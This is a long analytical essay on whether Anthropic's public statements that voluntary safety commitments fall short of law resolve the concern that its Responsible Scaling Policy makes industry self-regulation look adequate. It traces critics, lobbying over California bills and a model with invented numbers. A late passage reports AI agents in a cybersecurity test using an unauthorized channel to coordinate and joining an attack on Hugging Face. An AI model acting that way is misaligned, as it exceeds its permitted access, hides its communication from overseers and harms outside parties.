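# Whether Anthropic's own warnings that voluntary AI commitments are not enough answer the worry that it legitimizes self-regulation

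## Anthropic's safety policy and the worry that it makes self-regulation respectable

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude family of language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards around its models to what those models can do. The RSP is a voluntary commitment, meaning a safety promise that no law requires and no public authority enforces. Anthropic has repeatedly said that such promises cannot replace law.

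Critics argue that a company that looks responsible makes self-regulation seem adequate and so weakens the push for binding law. This is the legitimization worry. Anthropic has said publicly that its own voluntary commitments are not enough, and the dispute is over whether these statements, or disclaimers, remove the worry.

### How an if-then commitment works

"Scaling" means building larger models with more computing power. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better in general, but not which skills it will acquire, some of which could be dangerous. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which any new model might have a rocket booster. A company cannot list the right precautions for a model it has not built, but it can promise that if a model shows capability X, safeguard Y must be in place before the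 company goes further.

In 2023 Anthropic grouped these promises into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A chess program was ASL-1, and the chatbots of the time were ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 when it became operationally useful to someone planning a catastrophic attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model, or train a more powerful one, until its security could stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The deployed version also had to withhold the dangerous information even when world experts tried to extract it. The company tested its models at regular intervals as computing power grew, to find out when one had reached the next level.

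As Anthropic (2026) recounts in its announcement of the policy's third version, it put the ASL-3 promise into practice in May 2025 by activating safeguards that included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Yet its tests could not settle whether its models were dangerous enough to need these safeguards. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the same tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. In practice, the company has to decide on doubtful evidence whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, even though the commitment looks automatic from outside.

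The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 still has this conditional form. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons, the company promises protections at least as robust as those of ASL-3. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic introduced this separation in a February 2026 rewrite, when it also dropped its earlier promise to pause.

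### Who enforces it

Anthropic oversees its own policy. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, carries out the policy, interprets it, and approves the training and deployment decisions it covers. The board of directors approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members, according to Amodei, have no financial stake in the company. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the results were good.

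On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in its own compliance during the policy's first year, up to October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in the next version of the policy it lengthened the interval to six months, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse. A public regulator might well have agreed on every point, and Anthropic published the list voluntarily. Still, the company that missed the deadline had also set it, and it then judged how serious the lapse was and extended the deadline.

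Fairly sympathetic outside observers see the same limit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Williams and Freund came round to a mostly favourable view of the rewritten policy. But they concluded that its new reporting duties rest largely on Anthropic's account of itself, because the policy requires independent review of the company's risk reports only under narrow conditions.

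### Other voluntary commitments

The RSP is one of many voluntary safety commitments by AI developers. In July 2023, seven developers, including Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, do security testing before release and research ways of marking AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies explaining what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, with "frontier" meaning the most capable models.

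OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since the first RSP. California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of this once voluntary practice a legal duty.

### The legitimization worry

Legislatures tend to act on problems that no one seems to be handling. When a company publishes danger thresholds, appoints an officer to monitor them and reports its own lapses, its policy resembles regulation, and a busy official may conclude that the matter can wait. A lobbyist who opposes a bill can cite the same documents as proof that the industry already does what the bill would require.

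This worry doesn't depend on bad faith. If anything, the effect should be stronger the more responsible the company is, since lawmakers have less reason to regulate a careful developer than an openly reckless one. Lawmakers are also reassured about developers who have done nothing to earn it. A law would bind all developers, including those with the weakest policies, whereas a voluntary policy binds only the company that wrote it, and only until that company changes it.

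Critics raised versions of this worry within weeks of the first RSP, because the British government was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and had listed "responsible capabilities scaling" as a topic. In *Taking control*, a paper for the summit from the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, Miotti (2023) ranked the possible outcomes in three grades. In the lowest, governments endorse voluntary measures that leave companies to govern themselves, and scaling continues. His epigraph came from the physicist Max Tegmark, who had said that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbying firm behind "clean coal".

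Miotti's first objection to the policies themselves was that they reverse the burden of proof. In dangerous industries a company normally has to show that its plans are safe, whereas under an RSP development continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous. He added that no one outside the company could enforce the promises, that a company could set its policy aside if it judged a competitor reckless enough, and that nobody yet knew what safeguards the higher levels would need. He also complained that RSPs do not oblige a company to say whether it would pause. That was unfair to Anthropic's version at the time, which did promise to hold back, but the complaint has since become fairer.

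Miotti was not worried that the public would be falsely reassured. He cited YouGov polling in which 82 percent of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Campaigners like him quote such polls to support their case, but if the figure is roughly right, the people at risk of false reassurance in 2023 were ministers and their advisers.

Control AI campaigned to stop governments from endorsing scaling policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among the group's achievements that the summit's communiqué did not endorse these policies and that the British prime minister would not use the term even when asked directly. The group is judging its own influence here, and the communiqué's omission is weak evidence either way about whether governments came to feel less need for legislation.

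Other critics focused on the impression the policies give. The pseudonymous simeon_c (2023), who works on AI standards, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that RSPs skip a basic step of ordinary risk management, which is to state how much risk is acceptable and then show that the actual risk is lower. Anthropic's policy was called "responsible" even though it had no number like the one a nuclear regulator sets for the yearly chance of core damage. Among other things, the essay proposed renaming the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each one with a statement that they are unilateral promises made during a race, that nobody can show them to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Each document should also point to the regulation that the company issuing it thinks would be enough. So one of the earliest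 critics thought that a disclaimer, if blunt and prominent enough, would do much to correct the impression the policies give.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also objected to the name. In the dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* he said that the phrase presupposes that responsible scaling is possible and that continuing to scale is the default.

Some people who wanted binding rules thought voluntary policies could help. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the idea of RSPs and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation, but that even preliminary ones reduce risk because they make protective measures urgent and raise the chance of a pause if those measures are late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in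 *On the UK Summit* (2023), called it an excellent development that the biggest developers had all published safety policies, since outsiders could now compare them and governments could fix the faults or write the good parts into law. The disagreement with Miotti is mostly about whether governments will treat a published company policy as a draft to build on, which would speed up legislation, or as a sufficient solution, which would slow it down.

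Karpf (2026) renewed the objection in September 2026 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had just published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that developers in democratic countries agree on common rules, and that they coordinate with China. Karpf wrote that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but he argued that an industry should not shape its own regulation however good its leaders' intentions. He also argued that Anthropic puts its commercial plans ahead of its good intentions, noting that Amodei's alarm had not delayed the company's preparations to sell shares to the public.

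Karpf's strongest argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees. Karpf answered that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He then asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects them to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, more than modern bank examiners. Amodei's example of an evaluator, the nonprofit METR, also looks less independent because it grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that developed the idea of responsible scaling policies.

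The argument about pay is a forecast, and a statute could solve the problem by funding the evaluators publicly. Karpf also overstates when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because he says nearby that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, though only of a kind that suits Anthropic. Neither objection undermines the point about supervisors, which is that oversight is weak without a state behind it, whether or not any official has become less vigilant. That point supports the worry about legitimizing self-regulation only if governments will also mistake the weak arrangement for a strong one.

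### The reply

Anthropic can answer that it has warned governments not to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Amodei told governments at the 2023 summit that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Anthropic calls its current policy voluntary in the opening sentence, and later writes that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. In June 2026, as The New Republic reported, Amodei proposed that government have the power to block models it considers too risky. If the worry is that a careful company gives officials the false impression that an RSP is a sufficient safeguard, Anthropic has corrected that impression, and nobody who has been paying attention should be misled. It has even given something like the notice simeon_c asked for, though simeon_c wanted companies to warn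 governments against copying RSPs, and Amodei invited governments to take the best parts.

Anthropic's warnings that voluntary commitments are not enough answer this worry if officials judge self-regulation by what companies say about it. But officials may judge it by what they see a company do, such as setting thresholds, appointing a compliance officer and publishing reports. A minister could sincerely agree that voluntary policies are not enough and still put off a bill until the next session because the company seems to be handling the matter well.

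## What a disclaimer would have to do to answer the worry

A disclaimer would have to do more than correct a false impression, because a minister can agree with Anthropic that voluntary policies are not enough and still let a bill wait until the next session. A company's careful conduct could weaken binding law in at least four ways. Officials may conclude that the problem is handled, or that the companies are competent enough for the law to wait. Lawmakers may copy what companies already do, so that the law requires little of them. Opponents of a bill may cite the company's conduct and leave out its caveat.

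### Officials conclude that the problem is handled

Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, described this route in an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). He wrote that firms may regulate themselves to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are trying to solve the problem on their own and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. Malhotra was describing firms that want to prevent regulation, but an official could draw the same conclusion from the conduct of a firm without that aim.

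A disclaimer is most likely to work here, because the official holds a false belief that the company contradicts, but much still depends on the wording. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the idea when the first policies appeared, said that widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. The next sentence said that METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The two statements are consistent, but an official reading quickly could remember only one of them.

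In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c wanted part of the warning in capital letters and suggested that companies also admit that their measures probably do not reduce catastrophic risk to a reasonable level. The admission matters more than the capitals, because "voluntary promises are not enough" can mean only that some companies will break their promises or never make any. An official who reads it that way and trusts Anthropic to keep its word may still think that Anthropic's own models are safe enough.

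### Officials conclude that the companies are competent

An official can also accept that today's policies have gaps and trust the people who wrote them to fill those gaps in time. Two trade associations for the software and consumer-technology industries appealed to this kind of trust in August 2024, when they asked for a veto of California's SB 1047 (SIIA and CTA, 2024). The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The associations complained that it put the onus on "well-intentioned developers", and agreed with a commentator who thought it presumed the whole industry guilty. They also called the leading firms' work with the federal AI Safety Institute a sensible way to proceed. An official could find these arguments persuasive without believing that the voluntary work was sufficient.

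A disclaimer only partly addresses this, because the company is warning about its commitments, while the official's confidence is in its staff. The warning could backfire, since a company that admits the limits of its policy looks honest, and people tend to give honest companies more time. To change this official's mind, Anthropic would have to explain that good people are a poor substitute for law because its rivals may be less careful, its managers may leave, and competition may push it to drop a promise. Giving a date by which it thinks the law has to be in force would also help.

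Even then, some governments may have a reason to wait. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how public regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts affect one another over time. In the model, the possibility that firms will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also delays regulation. A government that wants those savings may already know that voluntary measures are imperfect, so it would learn nothing from a company saying so. The company would have to persuade it that the harm from delay will outweigh the savings, which is much harder to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

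### Lawmakers copy what companies already do

If the trouble with an RSP is that it is voluntary, the obvious remedy is codification, which means making it a legal duty. Here Anthropic's disclaimer may make matters worse. When Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation, he invited lawmakers to start from the company's own design. He did add that he did not want Anthropic's policy written literally into law, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. But he proposed building a law from the best elements of existing policies, and such a law will probably leave out anything no company has offered to do.

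Anthropic has recommended legislation in similar terms. When it endorsed SB 53, a later California bill, it said the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. When it welcomed a policy working group's report, it said many of the recommendations reflected industry practices it already followed. These are good arguments for passing a law, because they show that companies can comply, but they also imply that the leading company would not have to change very much. Codification still adds something, since SB 53 attached financial penalties to the commitments in companies' frameworks and required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

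A result from economics suggests that this problem could arise even if nobody is confused. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with a high-quality seller, a low-quality seller and a regulator that sets a minimum standard. If the high-quality seller can commit to a level of quality before the regulator announces the rules, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society ends up worse off. The seller's commitment in the model is genuine, so a warning against relying on it would not correct any false belief. Two firms competing on product quality are a loose analogy for AI developers, whose failures could harm people who never bought anything from them. The order of events is similar, though, because a leading AI firm settles its own practices while governments are deciding what to require.

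A modest first law does less harm if a stronger one can follow. simeon_c expected companies to push for the weak version of RSPs in law, and expected policymakers to accept it because it seems to promise safety without slowing progress. simeon_c also doubted that the weak version would improve quickly, citing aviation, where standards rose over decades, crash after crash. A commenter replied that enacting RSPs early would make better rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep reopening the question. He thought the disagreement was about speed, since if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, any later law may come too late to matter. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano gave another reason for optimism, which is that critics can use the concrete failings of a published policy to argue for legal requirements that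 go beyond it.

To block this route, a disclaimer would have to state what the law should require beyond what the company already does. The list of sufficient measures that simeon_c asked for would do this. The essay added that a company could promise to follow the list if all other large developers did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government permitted it under competition law. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry partly meet this requirement.

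### Opponents of a law cite the conduct

The fight over SB 1047 also shows how other groups use voluntary commitments. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allied organizations told legislators that they strongly opposed the bill. They said that they preferred a national approach, and that this was why many of their members had joined the White House commitments. In September a coalition used the commitments in the same way in a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, published by CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies. The coalition said it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps built on new federal safety standards.

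Neither passage shows that the argument changed a vote, and both groups also complained that state laws would fragment national policy. They were citing the White House promises, which Anthropic had made jointly with other developers, rather than the RSP. This makes Anthropic's position harder, because a company can print a warning at the top of its own policy but cannot attach one to a commitment it shares with others, and it does not write the lobbyist's letter. The most it can do is tell the same governor or committee that its voluntary commitments are no reason to reject the bill. A letter about that bill, sent to the person deciding, is harder to ignore than a general statement made at a summit a year earlier.

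### Reducing the worry and defeating it

A disclaimer reduces the worry if it improves the prospects for binding law compared with the same conduct without the disclaimer. One honest sentence in the right briefing might meet that low standard. To eliminate the worry, the disclaimer has to leave those prospects at least as good as if the company had never made itself look responsible. People who defend Anthropic by pointing to its warnings usually show, at best, that the warnings reduce the worry.

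Four situations need comparing:

- The company follows a voluntary policy and says that it is not enough.
- It follows the same policy and says nothing.
- It campaigns for a law but has no voluntary policy.
- It does neither.

Comparing the first situation with the second shows the effect of the disclaimer alone. Comparing the first with the last shows whether the company has, on balance, helped or harmed the chances of legislation. Christiano had that comparison in mind when he wrote that he had mostly seen people discuss voluntary RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. Campaigners who believe governments were ready to impose binding rules have a different alternative in mind, so they can agree with him about what RSPs do and still reach the opposite verdict.

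Campaigning without a voluntary policy is the easiest of the four to overlook. Amodei said that he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time for three months on the first RSP, and that a co-founder spent half of theirs. They could have spent some of that time arguing for legislation. But if a company demands rules it has never tried to follow, critics can say that the rules are unworkable or that the company doesn't mean what it says. It is not obvious which approach would have done more to advance legislation.

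All of this concerns only the political effect. Christiano wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, which is weaker than saying he would oppose them. A policy that prevents an accident may be worth having even if a bill loses some votes because of it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how far a disclaimer can go. Every number here is invented. Suppose that 60 percent of officials would support a binding law if Anthropic had no voluntary policy and said nothing. The policy lowers support by *d* = 10 points, to 50. Anthropic then issues its disclaimer. A share *r* = 0.5 of officials hear it, and a share *b* = 0.5 of those believe it. Among the believers, it restores a fraction *f* = 0.8 of the support that the policy had cost. The loss that remains is

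*d* × (1 − *r* × *b* × *f*) = 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 8 points.

So the disclaimer recovers 2 of the 10 points, although it works very well on the people who believe it. Out of every hundred officials, fifty hear it and twenty-five of them believe it, so it has no effect on the other seventy-five. If every official heard the disclaimer and nothing else changed, 6 points of the loss would remain. Even if all three fractions were 0.9, about 2.7 points would remain.

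The disclaimer would remove the loss by itself only if *r* × *b* × *f* equalled 1. Either every official would have to hear it, believe it and fully regain their earlier support for regulation, or *f* would have to be above 1, meaning the warning left believers keener on regulation than they were before the policy existed. If *r* and *b* were both one half, *f* would have to be 4. But *f* could also be negative, if the company's candour made officials trust it more and so feel less urgency.

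The conduct may also help. It shows that a developer can test its models against published thresholds and stay in business, which answers the objection that such rules are impractical. Call this gain *g*. The net effect on support is then

*g* − *d* × (1 − *r* × *b* × *f*),

and the break-even value of *g* is 8 points. Without the disclaimer it would be 10. The disclaimer therefore decides whether the company has helped or harmed the law's prospects only if *g* lies between 8 and 10. Below 8, the conduct does harm with or without it. Above 10, the conduct helps in either case, and the credit belongs to the conduct.

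The table adds one more invented figure, that campaigning without a voluntary policy would have raised support to 63 percent.

| What the company does | Support if *g* = 0 | Support if *g* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Voluntary policy, no disclaimer | 50 | 59 |
| Voluntary policy with disclaimer | 52 | 61 |
| Campaigning, no voluntary policy | 63 | 63 |

If *g* is 9, Anthropic can fairly say that its policy and disclaimer together did the law no harm, but a critic can just as fairly reply that Anthropic would have done more good by campaigning. *g* would have to reach 11 for the policy and disclaimer to do as much good as campaigning alone.

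Three of the four routes fit into this formula. The false belief that the problem is handled contributes to *d*, and *f* should be high for officials who hold it. Trust in the companies also contributes to *d*, but *f* should be lower for officials who have it, because they can believe the disclaimer and go on waiting. Opponents who quote the conduct without the caveat lower *r*. Copying doesn't fit, because the formula counts officials who support a law, not what the law requires. Suppose the prototype argument raises a bill's chance of passing from 50 to 60 percent but halves the protection it would give. The expected protection falls from 50 to 30 percent of what the full law would have provided, even though every measure of support has improved.

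### What evidence could estimate each quantity

Experiments are the natural way to estimate *d*. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group of officials about a voluntary programme, tell another group nothing, and compare how much regulation each group wants. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) did this for environmental programmes in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* and found that hearing about a programme reduced demand for regulation. But such an experiment measures *d* and part of *g* together, because people who read about a programme may also infer that its rules are workable. If an experiment finds a fall of 10 points, that figure already includes any gain the participants perceived, so adding all of *g* would count some of it twice. The net effect can also be an increase in support, as Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*,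 where announced changes in corporate practice could increase public support for laws requiring them.

The rest of *g* comes from things that a questionnaire cannot reproduce. Christiano expected RSPs to give governments information about existing practice, and to build the procedures and experience that many forms of regulation would need. Evidence of that would come from the legislative record, for instance from bills whose drafters borrowed from company policies, as Williams and Freund say happened in California. The record can show where a provision came from, but not what lawmakers would have written without RSPs.

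To estimate *r*, researchers could survey officials about what they remember Anthropic saying, or count how often letters and hearing transcripts that cite a voluntary commitment also mention its limits. Studies of when people believe companies that ask to be regulated bear on *b*. An experiment to estimate *f* would need a third group that reads about both the policy and the disclaimer, and would have to ask that group whether they believed the disclaimer.

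Such an experiment would overstate the disclaimer's effect, because everyone in the third group has just read it and *r* is therefore 1. With the invented numbers above, the loss would shrink from 10 points to 6 in the experiment but only to 8 outside it. Averages may also mislead, because a handful of people, such as committee chairs and a governor, can decide whether a bill survives. They are more likely than most officials to have heard what Anthropic thinks of voluntary commitments, and they also hear from more lobbyists.

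## Establishing what Anthropic has said about voluntary commitments

Anthropic has no standard disclaimer. Between November 2023 and November 2026 the company and its chief executive returned to the limits of voluntary commitments at least six times, and their wording grew stronger, though not steadily. The statements fall into three grades:

- Law would be useful. It would add something, such as outside checks, to voluntary measures that already work fairly well.
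- Law is necessary. Voluntary measures cannot do the job alone, at least not for long.
- Voluntary action is unsafe without law. The public is in danger until a law exists, even if the careful companies keep every promise.

An official who thinks a law would be merely useful can put it off until the next session without inconsistency, and one who thinks it necessary can do the same for a while. An official who believes the public is in danger without the law will find it much harder to wait.

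### The summit remarks of November 2023

Amodei spent most of his remarks at the Bletchley Park summit explaining how Anthropic's RSP works, and discussed regulation only at the end. He called scaling policies a prototype for regulation, "not intended as a substitute" for it, and said he did not want Anthropic's own policy copied into law. He hoped governments would turn the best elements of each company's policy into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

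This belongs in the mildest grade. Amodei gave no date by which governments should act and did not say what would go wrong if they never did. "Not intended as a substitute" describes Anthropic's intentions, but a policy can take the place of a law whatever its author intended. He said that stronger accountability would become necessary as risks grew, but he was talking about the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a whistleblower policy, so he may have meant only accountability inside the company.

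When Anthropic's remarks appeared on an online forum, one reader was glad that Amodei had made the point about regulation explicit but found the rest too weak. Amodei had said that for the most dangerous models Anthropic would probably need an "affirmative case", a positive argument that a model is safe, based on a detailed understanding of its inner workings. The reader liked the idea if it meant something close to a formal guarantee, but feared a diluted version in which a company declares a model safe because hired testers could not break it with the techniques they knew. Whether RSPs would make a good prototype depended on which version companies adopted.

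The same reader's biggest criticism was that the remarks let companies keep racing towards human-level general AI while they developed safety measures. The reader wanted Amodei to admit that an affirmative case might be extremely difficult to make, and to support international coordination to end the race. Amodei had conceded that a policy like the RSP needs a government behind it, but this does not answer the reader's doubt that the policy's contents would be adequate even then.

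### The call for targeted regulation, October 2024

A year later, in *The case for targeted regulation* (31 October 2024), Anthropic repeated the line about prototypes almost word for word, but with much more urgency. It told governments to act within eighteen months and warned that careful regulation "will soon be needed". It pointed to the speed of progress on a test of real programming problems, where the best score it cited had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. In 2023 it had warned that models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, and it now thought those risks were substantially closer.

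This puts the essay in the middle grade, and unlike the summit remarks, it set a deadline. The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026. Anthropic did not say what it would do if governments missed the deadline, so officials had no specific reaction from the company to fear if they let it pass.

The main reason Anthropic gave for enforcement was milder than the timetable. It wrote that enforceable regulation was important because "society will demand reassurance" that companies are keeping their promises. Anthropic was right that the public had no way to verify whether any company followed its own policy. But reassurance is a matter of trust, so an official who already trusted the companies, or who thought a voluntary audit would be enough, could consider the problem solved. Anthropic gave a better reason when it explained that disclosure rules would not be enough by themselves, because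 companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices" and still comply.

The essay also promotes voluntary policies. Anthropic called mechanisms like the RSP efficient and practical, urged the whole industry to adopt them voluntarily, and said it was convinced that companies could follow them and remain competitive. These statements help the case for a law by suggesting that the rules are workable, but an official who would rather wait could also quote them to justify delay.

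Anthropic asked for regulation with three features. First, it should require companies to publish a policy like the RSP and risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way to verify what they publish. Second, it should give companies a reason to write policies that would actually prevent catastrophes, for instance by setting standards that the policies must meet. Anthropic was undecided about how to do this and said it was open to different approaches. Third, it should be simple and narrow, because Anthropic feared that burdensome rules would discredit the whole effort.

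### The transparency proposal of 2025

In June 2025 Amodei wrote an opinion article for *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that he asked for a national transparency standard instead. Developers of powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them, publish their plans for reducing national security and other risks, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. He said that Anthropic already released such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies.

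The article argued less strongly that law was necessary than the essay of eight months earlier. In CNA's paraphrase, legal incentives to keep companies disclosing "could become necessary", because companies' own incentive to disclose might change as models grew more powerful. Still, this was a better reason than society's wish for reassurance, because it implies that any company, including Anthropic, may disclose a great deal while that suits its interests and stop when it no longer does.

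Within days, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) complained in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that the proposed law was too weak. They welcomed a prominent industry voice against the ban, but warned that weak regulation could legitimize the industry's behaviour and let it carry on as before, especially if a federal disclosure law also limited stricter state rules. They compared the article to the 2019 debate over facial recognition, when several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began saying they supported it. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits, although many advocates had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

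This moves the legitimization worry from the voluntary policy to the proposed law. A company can sincerely say that self-regulation is not enough and then propose a statute that changes little, and that sincerity makes the statute look more demanding than it is. The comparison with facial recognition shows that this can happen, but not that Amodei was doing it deliberately. His later account of 2025 is mixed evidence on that question.

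Amodei gave that account a year later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, which were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. He also wrote that transparency had been the right approach at the time, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Both explanations can be true, but an official in 2025 would have drawn different conclusions from them. The first means that Anthropic wanted more than it was asking for, and the second means that it thought more would be premature.

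In a footnote, Amodei drew on his experience with the RSP. He wrote that if a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant requirements will very likely take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. The 95 percent is illustrative, and he cited no measurement for it. He added that legislation is much harder to change than a company's voluntary framework. This is a serious argument for voluntary policies, and he made it in the same essay in which he asked for binding law.

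### Binding rules, June 2026

The essay appeared on 10 June 2026. Amodei wrote that the risks had now clearly arrived, citing in particular the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He said it was time to move from transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". He wanted governments to treat frontier models as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

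Anthropic's companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments had to play a larger part. The quotation refers to state laws that require companies to describe their safety practices. If legally required disclosure is not enough, voluntary disclosure can hardly be enough either, though the RSP also promises safeguards, which those laws may not require. In its June statements, Anthropic therefore says clearly that law is necessary. It comes close to saying that voluntary action is unsafe without law, but leaves readers to draw that conclusion.

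Amodei was less clear on television the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him proposing that government be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way", which fits the essay's limit of four risks. He also said that "we" had to work out how to make the technology reliable, "but the onus primarily falls on us". This is true of the engineering, because a regulator can't train a model. But a viewer who hadn't read the essay could easily take it to mean that companies should be mainly responsible for safety and that government should step in occasionally.

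### Voluntary action while laws are pending, September 2026

By September Amodei was more alarmed, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized channel to communicate and about 700 had joined the attack.

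The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that, because passing laws can take time, "in parallel with the regulatory route" companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". He also said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. On this view, laws are necessary, and voluntary action is a stopgap until they pass.

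Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful agents that had escaped their developers' intentions could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about that and about how slowly legislatures work, voluntary measures may be the only ones in place when the danger arrives. That makes them more important, but it also lets a government cite them to excuse delays to its bill. The passage's only safeguard against that use is the phrase "in parallel."

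The September essay also contains the most candid admission about Anthropic's own conduct, which Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Most of Anthropic's other warnings concern what less careful companies might do, whereas this one gives officials a reason not to treat even Anthropic's thorough-looking reports as complete.

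Amodei's remedy was also voluntary. In a post quoted by The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give permanent access to the evaluators he proposed for the whole industry, so that they could check its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Diario TI adds that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, with limited exceptions for confidential or sensitive material. It also says that the essay set no timetable for slowing down, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each company should slow.

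### Five principles and a fourteen-day wait, November 2026

Part of that vagueness disappeared on 30 November, about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law and, in the next paragraph, announced that Anthropic had taken "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework". The essay is a good test of the dispute because it both promotes Anthropic's voluntary steps and warns that such steps are not enough.

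Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes much of the proposal, and a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), fills in most of the rest. The law would have five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.
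2. Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
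5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures that go with them, and would block models that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if they posed no imminent danger.

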